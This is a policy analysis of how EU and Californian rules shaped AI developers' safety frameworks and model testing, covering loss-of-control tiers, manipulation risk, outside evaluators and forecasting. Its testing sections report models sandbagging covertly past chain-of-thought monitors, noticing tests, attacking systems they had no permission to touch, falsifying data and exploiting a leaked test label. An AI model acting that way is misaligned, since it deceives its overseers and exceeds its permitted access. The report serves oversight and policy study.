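OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the European and Californian texts in one sentence. The Californian half covers two things that SB 53 lists separately: evading control and committing crimes without human oversight. A company that wants one document for both regulators has an obvious reason to combine the two texts.

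OpenAI's figure for the scale of harm closely matches SB 53's, but the law counts deaths and serious injuries together, while OpenAI mentions only deaths. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI gives its figure as an example of severe harm, so it could still treat such an incident as covered.

For cyber offence and biological weapons, OpenAI has largely renamed the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, with High becoming Tier 2 and Critical becoming Tier 3. The new tiers therefore add almost nothing about when OpenAI would act. Tier 2 for CBRN even keeps the comparison with the tools of 2021. OpenAI also added a Tier 1 for models that offer little more than public sources do.

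OpenAI's compliance framework also adopts a heading from the Code that is broader than the thresholds below it. The heading covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls its category "Biological and Chemical" and lists nuclear and radiological threats only as a subject for research. OpenAI sensibly explains that it cannot fully study nuclear risk outside a classified setting, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and fissile material is hard to get. Comparing only the headings would therefore wrongly suggest that OpenAI now covers twice as many kinds of weapon.

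The rules seem to have led OpenAI to say more about loss of control. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework, the closest category with thresholds is AI self-improvement. The framework has no thresholds for a model's ability to deceive its developers, deliberately underperform on tests or undermine safeguards, which OpenAI treats as research topics. OpenAI's compliance framework has three tiers that combine autonomy with deception. A model reaches Tier 2 partly by being able to reliably escape detection, including when people monitor its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before an answer). OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

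Some of that standard's wording may have come from a competitor. OpenAI's Tier 3 describes a model with enough "situational awareness and stealth" that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, defines its levels of "instrumental reasoning" by the same two abilities and a very similar test. The Code requires companies to have tiers for loss of control but does not supply them, so a company that needs tiers quickly may look at what others have written. Both companies could also have drawn on the same research.

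OpenAI's compliance framework is less specific than its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, about what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at High needs robust safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The compliance framework does not set requirements for each tier, and in it OpenAI promises only to match its safeguards to a model's abilities and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

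The Code requires a framework to set out the safeguards for each tier and to estimate when the developer will reach a higher one. OpenAI's public document does neither, though the unredacted version sent to the AI Office may do both. The omission matters more in California, where the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework. OpenAI has named the compliance framework as its SB 53 framework, but its promise to protect a Critical model during development is in the other document, so breaking that promise would not break the SB 53 framework. California could still act if OpenAI made materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that case would be harder to make than one based on a breach of the framework.

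Anthropic has divided its documents in a similar way. In December 2025 it said that its compliance framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control, with tiers for evaluating them. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover a different list: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

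Anthropic's regulatory and voluntary documents differ on cyber offence. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by METR, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and said the right threshold was not yet clear. It then included cyber offence in the tiered system it wrote for regulators, but its voluntary policy still had no cyber threshold in July 2026. If Anthropic had only become more confident about where to set a threshold, it would probably have put one in both documents.

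The two companies give similar reasons for keeping two documents. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that exceed legal requirements. A company can have good reasons for this separation, since it can experiment more easily with a voluntary policy if a prosecutor cannot enforce each sentence. But the separation also means that the more ambitious promises tend to be less enforceable.

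### Harmful manipulation

Coverage of harmful manipulation is the clearest sign of the law's influence. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks, including this one, but SB 53 does not mention it. If a company covers it only in its compliance framework, the European rules are therefore a much more likely cause than California's.

OpenAI voluntarily tracked this risk, as "persuasion", in its first Preparedness Framework of December 2023. Under the second version, which was in force when METR compared the policies in December 2025, OpenAI tracked three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. METR also quotes five research topics from that version, and persuasion is not among them. So OpenAI had removed the category from its voluntary policy, then brought a version of it back in May 2026 in the document for regulators.

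OpenAI brought manipulation back as a risk, but in a weak form. It describes its approach as "exploratory" and sets no tiers for manipulation, although the Code calls for measurable tiers for every systemic risk a signatory identifies. OpenAI also says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than testing before release. This has some merit, because the success of an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, audiences and distribution, which a developer can't easily reproduce in a test. But the Code's definition of manipulation also includes persuasion over many turns of conversation, which a developer can test with volunteers before release. Anthropic did set a threshold when it tested Mythos 5.1 for influence campaigns. The difficulty of testing therefore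 seems a better reason for setting a rough tier than for setting none.

The timing of Anthropic's change suggests that the rules influenced it. The company's compliance framework did not list harmful manipulation among the risks it covered when it was introduced in December 2025. Anthropic had added it by 23 July 2026, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The thresholds listed for the voluntary policy on the same page still did not include it. Anthropic might have become more worried about persuasive models during those months, but that would not explain why only the compliance framework changed.

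Google DeepMind's case is harder to interpret because its voluntary framework includes manipulation. Version 3.0 has a "harmful manipulation" level for a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. Google DeepMind also calls this level exploratory, but unlike OpenAI, it describes what a model would have to do to reach it. The Code uses the same name for its category. Google DeepMind may have been preparing for the Code or may have reached the same category through its own research, but it is unclear from the document which.

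The other large developers had not followed by December 2025. METR's comparison lists these risks for them:

- **Meta:** cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons.
- **Microsoft:** CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy.
- **xAI:** malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons, and loss of control.

Meta's list is unsurprising, since Meta refused to sign the Code. xAI's list is more surprising because xAI signed the safety chapter, which obliged it to assess manipulation. xAI may have done this outside its public framework, and the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

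NVIDIA's is the only other policy in METR's comparison that names this risk, which it lists as "persuasion and manipulation". NVIDIA already had a framework in March 2025, when METR described it, so it may have adopted the category before the Code was final. Drafts of the Code were public by then and could have influenced NVIDIA. Still, developers were already thinking about manipulation, and the Code's drafters did not invent the category.

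### A framework to copy

A developer that needs a framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template with ready-made text and blanks to fill in. The template draws mainly on the Code, and the second source for its August 2025 version was METR's own comparison of existing policies. A company that used it would therefore adopt both the European legal structure and practices that the leading laboratories had developed voluntarily.

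In the section on biological and chemical weapons, for example, METR suggests a tier for models that significantly increase a non-expert's chance of making a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. To decide whether a model has reached this tier, the developer would compare it with three models that their own developers had concluded might have reached a comparable threshold: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A model with similar scores on the relevant benchmarks would count as having reached the tier unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicated otherwise. A small company using this text would therefore base its limits on judgments made by three of its largest competitors.

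Other tiers in the template are more precise than most of what the companies publish. A model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, succeeding half the time. It reaches the tier for automated AI research when it can complete realistic machine-learning projects of at least that length with the same success rate, or when it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

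METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank and noted that developers should define a measurable one. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the field is immature, because METR specializes in such measurements and had no commercial reason to avoid the subject.

Little evidence suggests that the largest developers have used METR's template. METR released it into the public domain, so a company could copy from it without giving credit. Phrases that come from the Code are not evidence of copying from the template, because a developer could have taken them from the Code directly. Features that METR invented, such as the eight-hour thresholds, would be better evidence, but OpenAI's compliance framework does not contain those thresholds. OpenAI credits METR with the original idea of responsible scaling policies, but took its weapons and cyber tiers from its own older document.

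Anthropic's compliance framework offers a slightly stronger hint of influence from METR's template. It covers "AI sabotage", a term that appears in neither the Code's four categories nor SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the template has a tier with nearly the same name. But METR took its list of possible acts of sabotage from earlier research, which Anthropic could also have read. The template is more likely to influence companies that have no framework of their own to adapt.

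### Are the documents more informative?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, when they wrote the study. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They published a score for each company on each criterion, with quotations and reasons.

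Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's policy contains all nine of METR's elements, so a framework can include all nine and still get only about a third of the available marks.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose two companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria, thresholds and audits. One company scores 60% on thresholds and 0% on audits, and the other does the reverse. Each scores 30% overall, but the peer ceiling is 60%. If their frameworks were identical, the ceiling would equal their score.

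The actual ceiling was 54%, three times the median, and good practices were spread among the companies. The gap between the ceiling and the median is therefore a rough sign of how much the frameworks still differed in substance, though disagreement or error in the scoring would also widen it.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
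| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Companies could gain the most from copying each other on governance. Anthropic scored 75% for describing an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where combining the companies' best practices would earn only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

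OpenAI's compliance framework, which came out later, has the same weakness. The company says it will keep risks within "acceptable levels" and that it decides by a "holistic judgment" whether a model has crossed a threshold, which the Code permits.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgment and that they checked whether commitments were present without assessing their quality. It is also debatable whether AI developers should already resemble nuclear operators, which have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores may be natural in such a young field.

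The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, later assessed nine companies in the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, six days after OpenAI published its compliance framework, and recruited seven outside experts to grade the companies from A to F, though not every expert graded every subject. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies, most of them known for open-weight models, received a D− or an F.

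The institute found that all five higher-graded companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It still concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could make decisions. Stelling and colleagues had also found these faults, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although the experts gave their own grades.

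We can't compare the 2025 percentages directly with the 2026 letters either, but we can compare the institute's overall grades with those in its previous edition, from winter 2025. Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, and Meta rose from D to D+. Those grades also cover matters such as military use and harm to users, so the frameworks could have improved without raising them. Still, they show that fuller documents were not enough to raise the top three companies' overall grades.

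Readers also need to know what has changed when a company issues a new version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and checked whether the company's own account of the revision would have alerted a reader to each material change. When the account had to identify both the commitment and the direction of the change, 64% of the changes counted as silent. The figure fell to 30% when any mention of the change was enough. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

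A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the results individually. No second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The gap between 64% and 30% also shows how much the result depends on what one expects a changelog to explain.

Companies differ widely in how they report revisions to their safety documents. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for recent versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Others publish itemised changelogs or a blog post, and xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. SB 53 should reduce this variation because it requires large frontier developers to justify any material change. Anthropic and OpenAI promise in their compliance frameworks to publish changelogs with justifications within 30 days, and Zhu notes that Anthropic's promise follows the statute almost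 word for word.

The law does not require a company to list each change or keep old versions online. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and the company removed the first three from the website that hosts the framework. Readers can see Anthropic's description of the changes but cannot check it against the earlier texts. Anthropic is more open in this respect about its voluntary policy than about its compliance framework.

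Evidence about disclosure in general is also discouraging. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, measures what developers reveal about their models and covers a much broader range of subjects than safety frameworks do. According to Zhu, its successive editions show an early improvement followed by a decline. Companies may be focusing on the disclosures the law requires and letting others lapse, but growing commercial secrecy could cause the same decline without any law.

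### What came only after the rules

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently and sufficiently. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and cases for testing compliance, reprints the passage.

The rules have not visibly led new companies to publish frameworks either. METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks in December 2025, and Zhu was still working with twelve in September 2026. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged companies including Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework. Both had promised a framework in Seoul. A count of public documents could miss a framework from a company such as Mistral, because under the Code a company could give its framework to the AI Office without publishing it.

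Among companies that already published frameworks, it is often impossible to tell which influence led to a change, because different influences could produce the same text. Meta had no loss-of-control category in METR's December 2025 comparison, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited it with provisions on the subject. Meta could have added them because SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control, because the Commission might compare Meta's measures with the Code even though Meta has not signed it, or because several competitors already had such a category.

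The paired documents support a firmer but narrow conclusion. The rules very probably explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have separate compliance frameworks, why OpenAI resumed covering manipulation and Anthropic began to, and why Anthropic has cyber tiers. They have had less visible effect on what the companies write for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five new versions between February and July 2026, and at the end of that period it still listed no threshold for cyber offence or manipulation.

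## Have the rules changed how models are tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities, and letting outsiders do some of the testing, before the Code applied in August 2025. Their tests have changed a lot since then, mostly because models became too good for the old tests or behaved badly in ways nobody had tested for. Those reasons have little to do with law. Anthropic's test for harmful manipulation is the most likely example of a test that exists because of the rules.

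### What the Code expects of a test

SB 53 leaves testing methods to the developer, so the detailed standards come from Europe. Samwald and colleagues require tests to be valid and reproducible, meaning that a score should reflect the ability being tested, remain accurate outside the test, and be the same when someone repeats the work.

Developers must also try hard to draw out what the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, or because it didn't have the software tools that a real attacker would give it. The Code therefore requires developers to at least match the efforts of people who might misuse the model, and to test it with the tools it will have in normal use. Developers must also reduce the risk of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

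The testers need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and the developer must give them adequate resources:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought, its "activations" (the numbers it computes internally) and the version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests
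- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
- time to design, run and analyse the tests, for which at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases
- enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineers to find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores.

Kodama and Chen describe the 20 days of testing as a recommendation. The Code gives the figure as an example, so a shorter test would not automatically break the rules.

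Independent outside evaluators are entitled to the same resources. The developer may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test. The developer may go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

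The Code also requires developers to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The new model must not create materially different ways to cause harm, must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and must have no other known feature that materially raises the risk.

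*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains and releases three models together: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and protects Sonnet in similar ways, it may not need to assess Sonnet from scratch. This seems reasonable, since outside evaluators are scarce and would learn more from testing the strongest model. The exemption is of little use for a new flagship, because it will usually beat its predecessor on the benchmarks.

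The exemption depends on accurate benchmark scores. A model that refuses many questions can look less capable than it is, so a company could mistake better refusal training for missing knowledge. The Code's elicitation rules should prevent this if the company follows them for what may be a quick comparison.

### The same companies before and after

The quality of system cards varied widely before the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reported that developers published them inconsistently and that many omitted safety tests entirely. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one in August, after signing the Code's safety chapter. The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted xAI to publish the card, but researchers at rival companies had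 also publicly criticised xAI for the omission.

OpenAI's record is fuller. The table compares its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini with its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September 2026, a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

| | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **CBRN weapons** | Question sets on laboratory work and biological threats | Three of the same question sets and a newer one; four tasks predicting the results of biology experiments |
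| **Cyber offence** | Hacking challenges | Finding flaws in real software and writing working attacks |
| **Loss of control** | Tests of scheming, sabotage and autonomous work | Tests of obeying restrictions, deceiving users and evading monitoring |
| **Harmful manipulation** | Not a tracked category | Not a tracked category |
| **Outside evaluators included** | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | SecureBio, Irregular, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
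| **Basis for the capability thresholds** | Preparedness Framework | Preparedness Framework |

Two of the outside evaluators are the same, since Pattern Labs has been renamed Irregular. The biology tests for the High threshold have changed little. One consists of 322 questions, and in each the model must find every correct statement about a problem in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.8%. This test was already in the April 2025 card, so the Code cannot be why it was introduced.

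OpenAI has changed its tests more at the Critical threshold, where it checks whether a model can help experts create new threats. It is retiring two tests and has added three that use unpublished results from real experiments. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry proteins from 35 mammals. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, which is a good scientific reason for the change.

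In cybersecurity, OpenAI retired its two older tests because they had become too easy. It now uses harder public benchmarks and an internal one built from software flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 100% on one of the public benchmarks, ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the score may overstate its ability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different one from 2024.

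OpenAI built another new test in response to an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test posed very hard hacking problems and included a shortcut: the model could steal the answer from a nearby system that it had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, while the newer Astra never did.

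Some of OpenAI's testing practices closely match the Code. The company tests helpful-only versions of its models, tries to break its own safeguards and compares the models' scores with those of human experts. But it did all of this before August 2025.

The time given to outside evaluators fits the Code less well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra, compared with the Code's 20, and could read its chain of thought on only two of those days. The UK AI Security Institute also had limited time to test whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, and did not complete the tests in which Astra would act as an agent. Other evaluators may have had longer, and OpenAI could argue that these particular tests needed less time. Still, one might have expected clearer signs of the 20-day figure in the first weeks of enforcement.

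Anthropic also used outside testers before it gave a legal explanation for doing so. The American and British government institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025, and Apollo tested an early version. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which now covers outside evaluators, followed in December. The manipulation test of Mythos 5.1 is better evidence of the Code's influence, because the 2025 card had no threshold for manipulation.

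### Why developers let outsiders in

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn and winter, the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Neither institute could force a company to take part.

Companies had their own reasons to agree. A government institute can bring knowledge of weapons that a company lacks, and its involvement reassures customers and politicians. Refusing might also have encouraged legislators to make testing compulsory, so the prospect of legislation may partly explain even the voluntary agreements.

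Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Commission had no power to enforce the Code that year.

The Code makes it harder for companies to stop using outside evaluators. A signatory that releases a new flagship without outside evaluation must explain to the AI Office why it qualified for an exception, and one that uses outside evaluators must explain why it chose them. A company under commercial pressure could quietly end a voluntary agreement, but it would find it harder to omit this explanation from its Model Report. OpenAI and Anthropic have not stopped using outside evaluators, so their system cards don't show whether the Code would prevent them from doing so.

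The Code also affects companies because others assess them against it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with the Code's text on outside evaluators, and the institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) does the same for elicitation. The eight include three Chinese companies and Meta, which refused to sign the Code, so a developer can get a poor public assessment for missing a standard it never accepted.

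### Two duties without a settled method

The Code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to test for harmful manipulation, but researchers have not agreed how. OpenAI had tests of this kind until early 2025. MakeMePay tested whether a model could persuade a second model to give it money. MakeMeSay tested whether it could get the second model to say a secret word without detecting the trick. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model's success at fooling another model is weak evidence that it could fool people.

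Experiments with volunteers come closer, but the Code covers influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers, which no company could ethically test in full. Choosing a threshold is also hard. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence, so models already on sale might cross a threshold set at equality with a human writer. A higher threshold, such as the ability to change the result of an election, would be impossible to test for before release.

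Anthropic nevertheless set a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI's public conclusions about GPT-6 Astra's capabilities do not cover it. OpenAI may have assessed manipulation in its confidential Model Report, but outsiders cannot compare the two companies on this risk.

The other unsettled duty is to forecast when a developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. Samwald and colleagues accept a range of dates or a probability distribution. Developers can choose their method, including surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

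The obvious way to predict when a company will reach a tier is to extend a trend. Suppose its next cyber tier begins when a model can solve hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours, and its current model can solve two-hour challenges. That length must double twice, which would take eight months if it doubles every four months, or 14 months if it doubles every seven.

Progress is often less regular than this. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the difficulty, in minutes, of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. The estimate rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 for the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which is more than three doublings. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, so the true increase could be smaller.

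The answer also depends heavily on which test the company extrapolates from. These are three of the four tests that OpenAI used for the Critical threshold in biology, with Astra's best reported score on each:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Packaging of viruses used in gene therapy | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |

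If each new flagship improved by the same amount, OpenAI would cross the first threshold after two more models and the second after 15. There is no progress on the third test to extrapolate. OpenAI chose the first two thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and says that setting them is difficult. A forecast would have to combine these results, and two competent teams could easily do that in different ways.

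Developers give their forecasts to the AI Office, and outsiders may never see them. If the forecasts were published, they would be easy to check afterwards. For example, OpenAI judged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and later that year that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it, so a forecast from that spring would already have been proved right or wrong.

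### China's fixed pass marks

China's rules are more prescriptive. To offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, companies generally have to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit a safety assessment. The national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine.

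TC260-003 requires the developer to build three banks of questions, test a random sample from each, and reach these marks:

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| That the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| That the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

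The third test stops a company from passing the second with a model that refuses everything. It includes harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history and culture, where a cautious company might otherwise block too much.

The European Code has no pass marks for a regulator to check, and a signatory can defend a poor score by pointing to its other safeguards. Fixed marks suit some risks better than others. A service could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first Chinese test. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but it would be far too many if the questions were about building a weapon. The 31 risks are mostly about what a chatbot says, and have little to do with whether it could carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

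The Chinese results are also less comparable than they appear, because China fixes the number of questions and the pass mark but lets each developer write its own questions. Two services could both score 92% on question banks of very different difficulty. The Code instead sets standards for the evaluators' expertise and resources, and it doesn't require the same test for every model either.

### What a clean result can prove

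Even with more resources, testers may be unable to answer some of the questions that regulators ask. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during a test produces the same results as one that never had it.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the model's ability to hide. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the test. If a model with a hidden objective would pass 20% of the time, then after a pass the chance that this model has one is

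(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 1%.

So the test has reduced the evaluator's concern by about four-fifths. If a deceptive model would pass 95% of the time, the same formula gives 4.8%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing.

OpenAI's results suggest that the second case is becoming more realistic. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can sandbag covertly, not that it would do so without being told to. But the Code requires developers to minimise this risk, and OpenAI, one of the best-equipped developers, concluded that it would probably be unable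 to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but because of this awareness and the short testing period, it did not consider the low rates substantial evidence in either direction. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem across the industry and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

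Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to measure bias. If Astra writes a working attack on a web browser, nobody needs to inspect its internals to know that it can. It is harder to conclude from behavioural tests that something is absent, and many release decisions depend on such conclusions. One example is OpenAI's finding that Astra is below the Critical threshold in biology. OpenAI itself says that its tests give only a lower limit on what a model can do.

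Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. In one study they cite, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such methods need access that outside evaluators rarely get, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the methods are not mature enough to be relied on alone. The Code lists activations among what evaluators may need, so a European regulator could ask for this kind of test without new legislation. But the words "as appropriate" give a developer room to refuse, particularly if it can point to a security risk.

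Another worry is that if every developer used the same benchmark, one mistake in it could mislead all of them at once, and they could all train their models towards the benchmark. OpenAI found such a mistake in one of the biology tests that it is retiring. The model was supposed to choose from five proteins without knowing how many were correct, but a label in the test's software included the phrase "single_true", and some versions of the model worked out from it that only one was correct.

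Astra's results also show the value of having more than one organisation test for the same thing. In OpenAI's test with the tempting shortcut, Astra never attacked the forbidden system. In a different test by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra faced a hard hacking problem and seemed to have internet access. It attacked outside targets, all of them simulated, in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in reality. Even so, OpenAI's result alone would have given too favourable a picture.

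The case for common tests is that regulators and customers can't compare models without them. Apollo gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same simulated research task, and Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, while Sol did so in 36%. Astra's rate would be hard to interpret without Sol's. Shared tests can also improve faster. OpenAI found that the public grading software for one cybersecurity benchmark often misidentified the cause of a flaw, and it sent its correction to the benchmark's maintainer so other companies can benefit.

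A fair comparison requires the same treatment of refusals as well as the same questions, as the virology test shows. Astra's plain score was 55.8%. OpenAI also reports an adjusted score of 63.1%, which counts every refusal as correct to avoid underestimating the model. The difference implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the questions, leaves refusals out, which would make the score 55.8 / 92.7, or about 60%. On another of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra's plain score of 63% is below the expert threshold of 80%, but its adjusted score of 90% is above it.

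Regulators could get much of the benefit of both approaches by requiring a small set of common tests with common scoring rules and letting outside evaluators design others. The Code encourages developers to share methods but does not name any test that all of them must run.

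## What happens when a developer departs from its own documents?

Sociologists use "decoupling" to mean a lasting gap between an organisation's formal documents and its daily practice. A hospital might adopt a hand-washing policy to satisfy inspectors while its staff wash their hands no more often than before. A single lapse that the hospital quickly corrects would not count. Decoupling tends to last when an organisation is rewarded for having a document and nobody checks whether it follows it in practice.

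Disclosure laws are vulnerable to developers departing from their own documents because reading a document is far easier for a regulator than observing a laboratory. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding but, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Proving a breach also requires an agreed reading of the text and knowledge of what the developer's staff did, and outsiders rarely have either. An accusation against OpenAI in the law's second month faced both problems.

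### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and that it was activating the associated safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but took this precaution because it could not rule that out.

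The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had not yet published its separate compliance framework, so the group relied on the Preparedness Framework. The protections that framework calls for at the High level include one against misalignment, meaning a model working against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without this protection.

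Gallagher gives the group's account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes that OpenAI announced the safeguards in the card's introduction but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

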